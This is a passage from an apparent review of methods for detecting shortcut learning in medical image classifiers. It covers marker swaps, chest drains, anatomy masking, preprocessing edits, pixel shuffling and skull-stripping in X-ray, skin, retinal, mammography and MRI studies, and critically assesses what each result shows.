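Chapagai and colleagues then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and tested whether this distinguished correct positive predictions from false alarms. On the NIH data, concentration did about as well as guessing, with an AUROC of 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer, while the networks' confidence scored 0.646 and 0.660. Adding concentration to an error detector based on confidence never raised its AUROC by more than 0.011, and it made the convolutional network's detector worse on the Hanoi data. That network's predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong on the NIH data but more likely to be right on the Hanoi data.

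The study looked for errors rather than shortcuts, and no doctors took part as readers. Even so, the maps for false alarms were usually about as plausible as those for correct predictions, which weakens the common view that a plausible map is reassuring.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the inspection of single maps with a statistical comparison called OSCAR. It needs three models: the one under test, one trained for the same disease on data balanced for an attribute such as sex, and one trained to predict the attribute. OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their importance to each model across the whole test set. It then removes whatever the balanced model's ranking can explain from the other two rankings and correlates what is left. A high correlation means that the tested model and the attribute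 model give importance to similar regions in a way that the balanced model doesn't account for.

The OSCAR study tested the method on fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI, with sex as the attribute. The correlations were stable across training runs and reflected how strongly sex and disease were associated in the training data. OSCAR can also locate cues that people can't see. The study describes the evidence as correlational, and two models may well focus on the same region but use different properties of it.

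Averaging over a dataset can also hide a cue that appears in only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the rankings image by image and groups images with similar patterns. Both methods require someone to name and label the attribute, so they can show where a suspected cue lies but are less useful for finding new ones.

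### Probes and attention heads

Probes can test for many cues quickly, but their detections are not equally reliable. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods, including probes, for detecting patients' sex, age or race in a model's internal representation. On artificial data containing no such information, three of the methods falsely detected it every time. Twelve of the methods could be run on these data, and requiring at least seven of them to agree eliminated the false detections.

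On real chest X-rays, simple probes detected sex but missed race, which some other methods flagged. A hospital that used only these probes might wrongly conclude that the model did not encode race. The evidence that it did is only moderate, because once Cajas and colleagues excluded the three methods that always raised an alarm, between two and four of the other ten flagged race. They also caution that a model can encode an attribute without relying on it.

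Pedersen and colleagues placed 17 probes at successive depths in MedCLIP, an existing medical image model, to try to learn what kind of cue it had picked up. Earlier experiments with artificial cues had suggested that diffuse noise affects a network's early layers and small objects its later ones. For pneumothorax in PadChest, the probes' confidence jumped in the early layers, which fits scanner noise. But the Imaging Dynamics images also carry an "R" marker, so the researchers could not tell from this result which cue was involved.

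Inspecting individual components of a network also doesn't show whether the network relies on what it encodes. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, and its *attention heads* determine how much information it draws from each patch. Muhumuza and Kalenzi examined all 144 heads of one such network in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (October 2026). In 123 of 200 chest X-rays (62%), one head gave the top left corner, where text often appears, more than twice as much attention as the centre. When they filled in the corner with realistic texture, attention to it fell in 158 of the 200 images.

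Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched off the same head in a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The predicted class changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% of the others. When three suspicious heads were switched off together, it changed in 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that other heads carry the same information, so the shortcut survives and tests of the output can't detect it.

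The results are equally consistent with a classifier that doesn't rely on the text. The head already attended to corners in a network trained only on everyday photographs, and that training can't have taught it to treat the text as a sign of disease. Comparing diagnoses before and after the corner was filled in would help show whether the classifier relies on the text.

### Searching without a checklist

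Despite these limits, explanations can suggest cues that nobody has listed. One way is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each of the model's internal representations as a combination of a few entries from a large *feature dictionary*. Many entries respond to one recognisable thing, such as a tube, so a person or a language model can describe an entry by looking at the images that activate it.

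In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues used this approach on pneumothorax. Each of their 1,152 training X-rays showed either both a pneumothorax and a drain or neither, so the drain predicted the disease perfectly. They built a dictionary of 12,288 entries and kept the 120 that best separated the two groups. A language model that saw no drain labels then scored each entry from 0 to 10 for how likely it was to be a spurious cue. It gave 38 entries a score of at least 8, including drains, heart monitor wires, text burned into the image and strips along the border. The instructions mentioned medical equipment, so the search was not entirely open-ended.

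Fel and colleagues then trained classifiers with a penalty for relying on the flagged entries. They measured accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of disease and drain, and reported the lowest. The lowest accuracy was 33.3% for an ordinary classifier and 56.0% for one trained on balanced data. Several of the penalised classifiers matched or beat the balanced one. This is good evidence that the flagged entries together captured the shortcut, though each test group had only 25 patients. It does not show that the original classifier used every cue on the list.

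Janizek and colleagues searched even more widely, using the 20,000 most common English words plus a list of dermatology terms. They used an image-and-text model to score how well each word matched each skin image. For each word, they found the direction in the tested model's internal representation that best predicted those scores, and calculated how a small step in that direction would change the probability of "malignant". This comes closer to measuring reliance than a probe does, but it changes the representation rather than the image. A direction also may not match the concept its word names, as with the direction for "hair", which responded mainly to scalps.

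The method was tested on models trained with artificial cues. When a cue's association with the label was reversed in the images used for the search, the method still identified the direction of the cue's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated words with outputs. The tested method failed for cues defined by their position in the image, which saliency maps handle well.

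In the skin images, "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) were among the words that most raised the probability of malignancy. The images that best matched these words actually showed the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. Researchers already knew that skin models can use this ink, but the search found it without anyone having to name it beforehand.

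Janizek and colleagues treat such findings as hypotheses, so they tested this one by adding blue and purple dots to generated images of skin. As expected from the search, the dots raised the model's predicted probability of malignancy on darker skin with or without example cases in the prompt, but on lighter skin only without them. Testing only one prompt could therefore have missed the model's reliance on ink for patients with lighter skin.

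## Editing visible cues in existing images

Visible objects, such as position markers, are the easiest cues for an investigator to edit in a fixed-model test.

### The basic test

The investigator first chooses images of both ill and healthy patients, without looking at the model's scores, and leaves out any in which the cue covers the part of the body that shows the disease. The investigator then adds the cue, removes it, or swaps it for the version that usually appears with the opposite diagnosis. The investigator also makes a *sham edit* to a copy of each original image, using the same tool on an area of the same size that doesn't contain the cue. The model then scores the original, the image with the edited cue, and the sham edit.

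For example, a model might give an X-ray a probability of 0.70, 0.55 after the marker is removed, and 0.68 after a sham edit to the background. Editing alone seems to account for 0.02 of the 0.15 drop, which leaves 0.13 for the marker. Because all three scores are for versions of the same patient's X-ray, differences in age or severity can't explain the result.

The mean change in score can be zero even when individual scores change a lot, for example if removing a marker raises half the scores and lowers the other half. Investigators should therefore also report the average size of the changes, ignoring direction, and the flip rate. *Look at What Matters* (2026) reports both for networks that grade diabetic eye disease. When the researchers inserted markers into retinal photographs from one dataset, their own method's probabilities changed less than those of two rival methods, but 48.2%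 of the images still received a different grade.

### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 X-rays

DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays to find out what their COVID-19 networks had learned. Saliency maps had often highlighted the position markers, whose style differed between the positive and negative images, so the researchers swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray.

They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. The positive image's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 and the negative image's rose by 13.85, so the odds became about 280 times lower for the first image and about a million times higher for the second. A change this large doesn't always alter the diagnosis. An image that started at log odds of −15, a probability of about one in three million, would end at −1.15, or 24%.

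As a control, DeGrave and colleagues swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and counted how many had a larger effect than the markers. The p-value is (r + 1)/(n + 1), where r is the number of random swaps with a larger effect and n is the total number of random swaps. For the positive image it was 0.001, so none of the random swaps lowered the output as much as the markers did. For the negative image it was 0.005, so four random swaps raised the output more.

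The control rules out the possibility that any pasted rectangle of that size would have had the same effect through its visible edges or mismatched brightness. Without this control, the opposite directions of the two changes would be weaker evidence of a shortcut, because any damage that made each image less typical of its class might also lower a high score and raise a low one.

But few random patches contain a bright letter, so the control can't show whether the networks responded to the marker's style or to any bright object in that position. Swapping in a marker from another image of the same class would help distinguish these possibilities.

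The second experiment tested patient positioning. The shoulders tended to reach the top edge of the positive images but appeared slightly lower in the negative ones. DeGrave and colleagues moved the collarbones and shoulders in a negative image to its top corners, and the log odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57. They then moved 1,000 random patches of the same size to the same corners, and the shoulders again had a significantly larger effect (p = 0.005). Since the random patches also covered the original corners, hiding those corners can't fully explain the increase.

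Each of these changes was measured on a single X-ray, and the 1,000 in the control refers to patches, not patients. The experiments are good evidence that the networks could respond strongly to markers and positioning, but they don't show how often this changed a diagnosis. Measuring that would require making the same edits to hundreds of images.

### Skin markings and chest drains

An investigator can also change the cue before taking the picture. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without violet surgical ink. They tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe on both sets of pictures, then cropped the ink out of the marked pictures and tested the network again.

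| Version of the image | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped to remove the ink | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58 among the 107 benign moles. AUROC fell by only 0.047, because it depends on the order of the scores and the ink tended to raise them all. Reporting only the AUROC would have understated how serious the failure was.

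Real ink avoids the artefacts of digital editing, although two photographs of the same mole may differ slightly in angle or lighting. The study had no sham condition, such as a mark in another colour, so it can't show whether the effect was specific to violet ink. The cropped images are also hard to interpret because they gave better results than the unmarked ones. Cropping must have done more than remove the ink, perhaps by cutting out other distractions or making the mole fill more of the picture.

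The same group later superimposed scale bars on skin images. According to the abstract in Physician's Weekly, four of the bars cut the network's specificity to between 0% (every benign mole classified as a melanoma) and 43.9%, while sensitivity did not change significantly.

The best-known studies of chest drains compare subgroups of patients rather than edit images. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. The overall AUROC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

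*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with networks trained on up to 24,000 X-rays from CheXpert, the Stanford collection. With the largest training set, the AUROC on other CheXpert images was 0.85 for pneumothoraces with drains and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.81 and 0.66 on NIH images. The gap therefore persisted at another institution, as one would expect of a cue that comes from routine treatment.

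These results are consistent with a shortcut but don't prove one, because patients with drains may have had larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see. The comparison patients in the tests by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had neither a pneumothorax nor a drain, so the study couldn't show whether a drain alone raises the score. X-rays of patients who have a drain for another reason would help test that.

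Erasing the drain from the same image would be a more direct test, but a drain is harder to erase than a marker. It often crosses the lung, and a careless edit could damage the thin line at the lung's edge that reveals a pneumothorax.

Not every model has this weakness. Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial system on several subgroups, including patients with drains. It did not perform meaningfully worse in any subgroup than it did overall.

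### Hiding the anatomy

Researchers can test for shortcuts without a list of suspected cues by covering the part of the image that a doctor would need and checking whether a network still gets the diagnosis right. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used this method on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest and 1,345 retinal photographs from the Chákṣu collection.

They made five versions of each dataset. One had full images, two had the lungs or optic disc blacked out, and two had everything else blacked out. In each pair, one mask followed the exact outline and the other used a surrounding rectangle, because an exact outline still reveals the shape of the hidden structure. They trained networks on each version and tested them on all five.

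On the chest X-rays, networks did well even when a black rectangle covered the lungs in both training and testing. Their lowest AUROC across the five conditions was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view scored 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks were using information beyond those three variables.

Some conditions leave real signs outside the lungs, such as an enlarged heart, which may remain visible when an exact mask hides only the lungs. The researchers therefore showed masked images to a radiology resident, who found only two of the 35 conditions, including an enlarged heart, in images without lungs. This makes it unlikely that visible signs of disease explain the networks' results, although a single reader could have missed some.

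The high scores show that the surroundings contain usable information, but these networks were trained on images without lungs. The networks trained on full images provide more direct evidence, because for all five conditions they did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs.

Unfamiliar input may explain part of the difference in that comparison, because showing only the lungs blacks out most of the picture, and it changed the networks' internal representation more than hiding the lungs did.

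On NIH images, the networks that Sourget and colleagues had trained with rectangles over the lungs had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.58, so most of what they had learned was specific to PadChest. Networks trained on full images also did much worse on NIH images than on PadChest, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.72.

The same test showed no sign of a shortcut in the retinal photographs. Networks trained and tested on images with the optic disc masked had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.44, depending on the mask, compared with 0.68 for full images and 0.78 for the disc alone. This is roughly what one would expect if the networks detect glaucoma from the optic disc, the clinically relevant region.

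Doctors judge glaucoma partly by the size of the cup, a hollow in the optic disc, relative to the whole disc. Disc size alone is not a sign of the disease. In a further edit, the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only, and the AUROC of the networks trained on discs rose to 1.0. These networks evidently gave higher scores to larger areas.

Masking had missed this cue because it lies inside the region the mask preserves. The result doesn't prove that networks trained on full photographs also use disc size, since a black surround makes the size of the visible area unusually obvious.

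### Showing the model only the cue

The opposite design removes everything except the suspected cue. Mammograms often carry text markers that give the side and angle of the view. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, erased the breast from every image and trained a network on the view markers alone. The network detected cancer with an AUROC of 0.691 on screening examinations from a US hospital and 0.542 on those from a British collection.

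Cancer was about twice as common in the US images without markers (2.6%) as in those with them (1.2%), and the network had learned this association. A missing marker helped predict cancer in this dataset, although no doctor would treat it as a sign of the disease.

The score of 0.691 shows that a network can learn to predict cancer from the markers, but not that a network trained on whole mammograms relies on them. The marker-only network had no other input, whereas an ordinary network is also given images of the breast tissue, which predicts cancer much better. Training may therefore give the markers little weight.

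Tsue and colleagues removed all marks outside the breast before training their later models. This was a sensible precaution, but it did not show how much a network trained on unaltered mammograms would have relied on the markers. Measuring that would have required training such a network, then adding or erasing markers and comparing its outputs.

A low cue-only score doesn't rule out a shortcut either. The counts in the study imply that about three quarters of the US training images had view markers, compared with less than 4% of the British ones. Cancer was far more common in the British collection. A network trained on both collections could therefore have used a marker to recognise a US image and give it a lower cancer score, even though markers predicted little within the British images.

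### Edit artefacts and how to check for them

Every edit risks changing more than the cue. In *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation*, Matsuoka, Farina and colleagues (2025) prompted an image generator to remove labels and other marks outside the hand from 200 children's X-rays while preserving the anatomy. The edited images looked realistic, but a bone-age model's average error rose from 6.26 to 30.11 months.

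The generator had been free to redraw the entire image, and it had also altered the bones. Some growth plates, the gaps that close as a child matures, now looked fused, and the model overestimated age by an average of 28 months. An investigator who saw only the numbers, and not the altered bones, might conclude that the model had relied on the labels.

A simple safeguard is to let the tool edit only a small crop, then paste the result back so that every other pixel stays the same. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MedQA-MM* when they removed arrows and similar hints from 200 images in medical exam questions. They also checked each edit for new artefacts and lost medical content, and human reviewers judged 45 of 46 sampled edits valid.

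The most thorough recent checks come from Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026). In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, they used software to replace the lesion in each of 219 images with plausible surrounding texture. For a sham edit, they used the same tool to fill an area of the same shape elsewhere, leaving the lesion intact. They then asked nine commercial vision-language models whether the finding was present.

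The main measure was the share of erased images in which a model stopped reporting the finding, minus the same share for the sham edits. A model that answered "absent" whenever it detected an edit would score zero, because it would do so equally often for both. The nine models scored between 0.269 and 0.470, and they still reported the finding in 41.1% to 61.6% of the erased images. Investigators can use the same subtraction for a nuisance cue, but a sound model's score should then be close to zero.

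Gurram and colleagues also repeated the edits with two other tools, in case the first left a recognisable trace. They separately filled a ring around intact lesions to test whether editing near a lesion was enough to change the answer.

Finally, they showed a sample of images to a radiologist and a gastroenterologist without saying which had been edited. The specialists still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images, so many of the erasures may have been incomplete. In the 20 images the specialists accepted as free of the finding, the nine models still reported it 43.3% of the time. The main result therefore held in these images, but the sample was small.

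Results on edited images may not carry over to ordinary ones, even when the edits are well controlled. The team trained a smaller model on edited images, and it still reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair showing the same patient with and without a polyp, it did no better than the model it was built from. Developers who train a model to ignore an edited cue could be misled in the same way if they test it only with similar edits.

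*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaces the whole X-ray with a real one from another patient who has the same finding. This avoids edit artefacts, but it also changes the anatomy, positioning and equipment, so it can't isolate a single cue.

Investigators also need to know that their test can detect a shortcut. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026), which uses AI-generated edits, includes classifiers trained to detect one known feature and another trained on shuffled labels. A good test should pick out the known feature in the first group and find nothing in the shuffled-label classifier. For position markers, investigators could run the edits on a model deliberately trained to rely on them. If the test misses that model's shortcut, a negative result for the hospital's own model is only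 weak evidence that it ignores the markers.

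## Changing preprocessing, contrast and texture

Scanner texture is the fine pattern of noise, sharpness and contrast that a device and its software leave in an image. Investigators can't erase it as they would a marker, so they usually process the same image in different ways. They then either run an already trained model on the different versions or train a separate network on each one.

### How processing changes texture

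*Windowing* determines which part of a CT scan's range of values is visible. CT values are in Hounsfield units (HU), with air at about −1,000 and water at 0. Values below the window appear black, and values above it appear white. The lung window in *RadAgent* (2026), which describes an AI system for reading chest CT, runs from −1,350 to 150 HU (a centre of −600 and a width of 1,500). The window for the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, runs from −125 to 225 HU. Noise that spans 40 HU takes up about 3% of the grey scale in the lung window and 11% in the mediastinal one, so the same scan looks much grainier in the mediastinal window.

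An investigator can shift or narrow the window slightly and export the scan again. A large change would remove clinical content. For example, most of the lung is black in the mediastinal window. Windowing can also create differences within one dataset. *PadChest* (2019), the paper that introduced the Spanish X-ray collection, reports that its images were rescaled with the window values in each file "when available", so files without those values must have been processed differently.

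*Resizing* combines neighbouring pixels, which smooths out grain. An image 3,000 pixels across loses more fine detail when shrunk to 224 pixels than one 500 pixels across. *JPEG compression* divides the image into small blocks and stores the fine detail in each block less precisely, so a low quality setting removes grain and can leave visible block edges. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) tests a detector of AI-generated chest X-rays on 256-pixel images shrunk to 192, 128 or 64 pixels and enlarged again, and on images compressed at quality settings of 95, 85, 75 and 50.

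*Sharpening* typically adds the difference between an image and a blurred copy back to the image, which strengthens both edges and grain. *Noise filters* do roughly the opposite by averaging neighbouring pixels. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026) uses two strengths of blur to imitate differences in scanner sharpness and two levels of added noise to imitate differences between detectors. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) tests a filter by adding noise to CT slices and giving them to a fixed classifier, either directly or after a denoising network has cleaned them. It cautions that this artificial noise lacks the correlations of real scanner noise.

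*Intensity normalisation* can make a test meaningless. A common method subtracts the image's mean brightness *m* from each pixel *x* and divides by the standard deviation *s*. Suppose an investigator first multiplies every pixel by a positive number *a* to change the contrast, then adds *b* to change the brightness. The mean becomes *am* + *b* and the standard deviation becomes *as*, so the normalised pixel is

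[(*ax* + *b*) − (*am* + *b*)] / *as* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*,

which is what it was before the edit. A model that normalises its input in this way will pass any such test, unless the edit pushes some pixels past black or white. The result says nothing about sharpness or grain, which this kind of normalisation doesn't remove.

Testing an image change at several strengths in both directions makes the results easier to interpret. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) multiplies the contrast of chest X-rays by 0.2, 0.4, 1.8 and 2.5. If a model uses high contrast as a shortcut, its scores should rise at the two higher settings and fall at the two lower ones. If performance worsens in both directions without this shift in scores, unfamiliar input is a likelier explanation.

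### When a fixed model's output changes

Editing the whole image makes it harder to keep the clinical content unchanged. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, tested a fixed nodule detector on about 180 chest CT scans altered to simulate scanner changes. Extra noise lowered the detector's confidence, mainly for nodules smaller than 6 mm. Noise can hide a small nodule from any reader, so this drop could occur without a shortcut. Simulating a different reconstruction kernel, which changes image sharpness, altered the nodules' measured diameter but not the detector's confidence.

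A simulated edit can also overstate one real effect and understate another. The simulation changed the diameter by about 1 mm, compared with 0.27 mm when Soliman used scans actually reconstructed with two kernels, but the real kernels changed the measured texture about eight times as much as the simulated ones.

In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) checked whether simple image edits could predict how pneumonia classifiers would perform on another manufacturer's X-rays. They trained 18 classifiers on PadChest images from either Philips or Imaging Dynamics machines and tested them on images from the other manufacturer, matched for age and pneumonia. Separately, they changed the gamma (a curve that brightens or darkens the mid-greys), contrast, brightness, sharpness or blur of the original test images.

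The performance changes after these edits were only weakly correlated with the changes on the other manufacturer's images. Sharpening, the best of the five edits, had a correlation of 0.30. The edits underestimated the drop on Philips images and did not predict the improvement on Imaging Dynamics images. Stammel and colleagues point out that such edits resemble the random variations that developers add during training, so models may have learned to ignore them. Passing a contrast test offers little reassurance about how a model will perform on a new scanner.

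Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve pathology foundation models and two older networks with a much larger set of edits. They left each pretrained model unchanged, trained a single layer on top of it to recognise cancer or abnormal tissue, and edited the test images in eleven ways. They used software from *REET* (2022), which gave examples of tissue images whose predicted label flipped after small changes.

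Instead of applying the same edit to every image, the software searched for the version that did most damage to the model's prediction, within a limit on the edit's strength. Yajnik and colleagues raised the limit in even steps and averaged the results into a *Perturbation Performance Index* (PPI):

PPI = (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + … + *A*ₗ) / *L*,

where *L* is the number of steps and each *A* is the AUROC at one step. The PPI was roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for noise, brightness and compression, 0.6 to 0.75 for changes in stain and colour, and 0.8 to 1.0 for blur, rotation, cropping and zoom.

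The PPI mixes accuracy with stability. A model whose AUROC stays at 0.70 has a PPI of 0.70, whereas one whose AUROC falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.5 has a PPI of 0.75, despite being far less stable. Edits that only hid the disease would push the AUROC towards 0.5, but the lowest average, 0.4, is worse than guessing. This is possible because the edits were unusual: the search used the correct label to find the most harmful one.

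Scanner noise is not selected in this way, so the results measure worst-case fragility and provide little evidence about shortcuts. They suggest that using a larger model is not a dependable remedy, since the improvement levelled off beyond about 300 to 600 million parameters.

### Traces that survive standardisation

Developers often try to remove site cues by processing all their images identically. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested this on 100,000 frontal X-rays from each of four collections: ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. They stored all the images as JPEGs with the same size and compression setting, cropped them to the lungs, covered the top corners and normalised each image. A network trained to identify which collection each image came from was still right about 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

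The network did almost as well when it was given only images of the heart, the lungs and nearby vessels. It still reached about 89% on drawings of the organs' outlines, which contain no scanner texture. The collections must therefore also differ in the patients' anatomy, their positioning or how the software traced their organs.

Resizing can distort images in ways that reveal which dataset they came from. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) shrank everyday photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarged them again and subtracted the originals, leaving only the distortion from resizing. Networks trained on this distortion identified the source dataset more accurately than networks trained on the photographs, with one design reaching 88.5% compared with 84.2%.

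*Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, 2026) reports that the normal and suspicious images in a public copy of a Saudi mammography collection had no dimensions in common. Image size alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.979. After the researchers resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, four simple measures of sharpness and contrast still separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.847. Some of that separation could come from the findings themselves, because a suspicious mass can alter the contrast of a mammogram.

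Toufah and colleagues recommend running such checks before training and investigating the dataset if the AUROC exceeds 0.60. Passing the texture check does not rule out other shortcuts. One part of a Chinese collection passed with an AUROC of 0.581, but the serial numbers in its patient identifiers predicted cancer with an AUROC of 0.993.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, developed a check for one cue at a time. They randomly divided 46,894 normal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR into two halves and changed either the contrast or the sharpness of one half. They then trained networks, which they called "shortcut detectives", to tell the halves apart. Because none of the X-rays showed disease, the networks had to learn the change.

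Each detector then had to pass two tests. The first used COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and period. A detector should not be able to separate these groups unless it responds to the disease itself. One network design had an AUROC of 0.56 for sharpness and 0.48 for contrast. In the second test, adding the cue to the positive images raised the AUROC to 1.00, and adding it to the negative images lowered it to 0.00.

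| COVID-19 collection | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (Valencia region) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC (several US institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Only COVIDx, a widely used public collection, showed a strong association. A COVID-19 network trained on COVIDx had an AUROC of 1.00 on images from the same collection but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. One trained on the Henry Ford images had an AUROC of 0.78 on new Henry Ford images and 0.75 to 0.79 on the other three collections.

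One would expect this pattern if the first network had used contrast or sharpness as a shortcut, but COVIDx may also contain other cues. The detectives examine a dataset rather than a diagnostic model. Zhang and colleagues could have tested whether the finished COVID-19 networks relied on contrast and sharpness by changing both in the images given to them. A low score also rules out only one cue in a collection, and DeGrave and colleagues found differences in patient positioning in COVID-19 images from the same Spanish region as BIMCV.

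### Shuffling the pixels

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, used a retraining test to estimate, without any external data, how a model would perform elsewhere. They randomly rearranged the pixels of each training image, using a new arrangement on every pass through the data, and trained a new network on the shuffled images. Shuffling destroys the anatomy but preserves the histogram, the number of pixels at each brightness. If the new network performs better than chance, it must be using the histogram.

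Ong Ly and colleagues assumed that this information was a shortcut that would fail at another hospital. They therefore deducted the shuffled network's advantage over guessing from the ordinary network's score:

estimated external AUROC = source AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5.

For MIMIC-CXR, the ordinary network scored 0.85 on new images from the same collection and the shuffled one scored 0.63. The estimate is 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72, or 0.73 in the published table, presumably because the inputs were rounded. The ordinary network's actual AUROC on CheXpert was 0.73. These are the results for all the X-ray and CT datasets:

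| Trained on | Tested on | Source | Shuffled | Estimated | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
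| Public COVID-19 X-rays | Toronto COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Diagnostic CT (lung scarring and inflammation) | Radiotherapy planning CT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The correction helped most where the source score was badly inflated. For the network trained on CheXpert alone, it increased the error. The uncorrected score was too high by 0.02 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.03 on ChestX-ray14, while the corrected estimate was too low by 0.05 and 0.04. For the network trained on both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the uncorrected score and the corrected estimate were each off by 0.05.

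The study also covered heart tracings, lung sounds and medical notes. Overall, the estimates averaged 0.04 too low, while the uncorrected scores averaged 0.20 too high. Because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in that average, the typical error was larger, closer to 0.05. The largest error was for heart tracings, where the estimated AUROC was 0.52 and the observed AUROC was 0.70.

The method is a retraining test, so it doesn't examine the original network. Suppose a network trained on intact MIMIC-CXR images had reached 0.85 using only anatomy. A second network trained on shuffled images could still reach 0.63, and the formula would deduct 0.13 for a shortcut that the first network did not use. The formula also gives one estimate per training set, although the same network can perform differently at different hospitals.

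Some of the deducted information may be medically relevant. For example, fluid around the lungs adds bright pixels to an X-ray, and shuffling doesn't remove them. Ong Ly and colleagues tested the networks trained on shuffled images on shuffled external data, where the average AUROC was 0.52. This supports their assumption that histogram information rarely helps elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the information was spurious, because a different brightness setting could also cause a network that had learned the real brightening from fluid to fail.

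Shuffling also destroys most scanner texture, because grain and sharpness depend on how neighbouring pixels differ. A low score on shuffled images therefore can't rule out a shortcut based on a scanner's sharpness.

### Removing the skull

Skull-stripping is a routine step that uses software to remove everything outside the brain from an MRI scan. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) argue that this step gives networks an artificial cue. They used 990 scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people, matched for age and sex, all from the ADNI research collection.

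Software first warped every brain to fit a standard template. The researchers then prepared each scan with and without the skull. They also converted both versions to black and white at thresholds of 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter. This removed the contrast between grey and white matter but preserved shapes, including the fluid-filled ventricles at the higher thresholds.

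They trained the same small network separately on each of the eight versions, up to 30 times per version, with different divisions of the data and different starting weights. No person's scans appeared in both the training and test sets. The average accuracies were:

| Version of the scan | Skull left in | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Full greyscale | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, 13.75% threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
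| Black and white, 27.5% threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, 41.25% threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Removing the skull raised accuracy by about ten points, and then discarding the greyscale made almost no difference at the highest threshold. Saliency maps for the skull-stripped scans concentrated on the edge of the brain and looked similar with and without greyscale. Tinauer and colleagues concluded that the networks relied on the outline created by skull-stripping and on other volume information, but little on brain texture, and they described this as shortcut learning.

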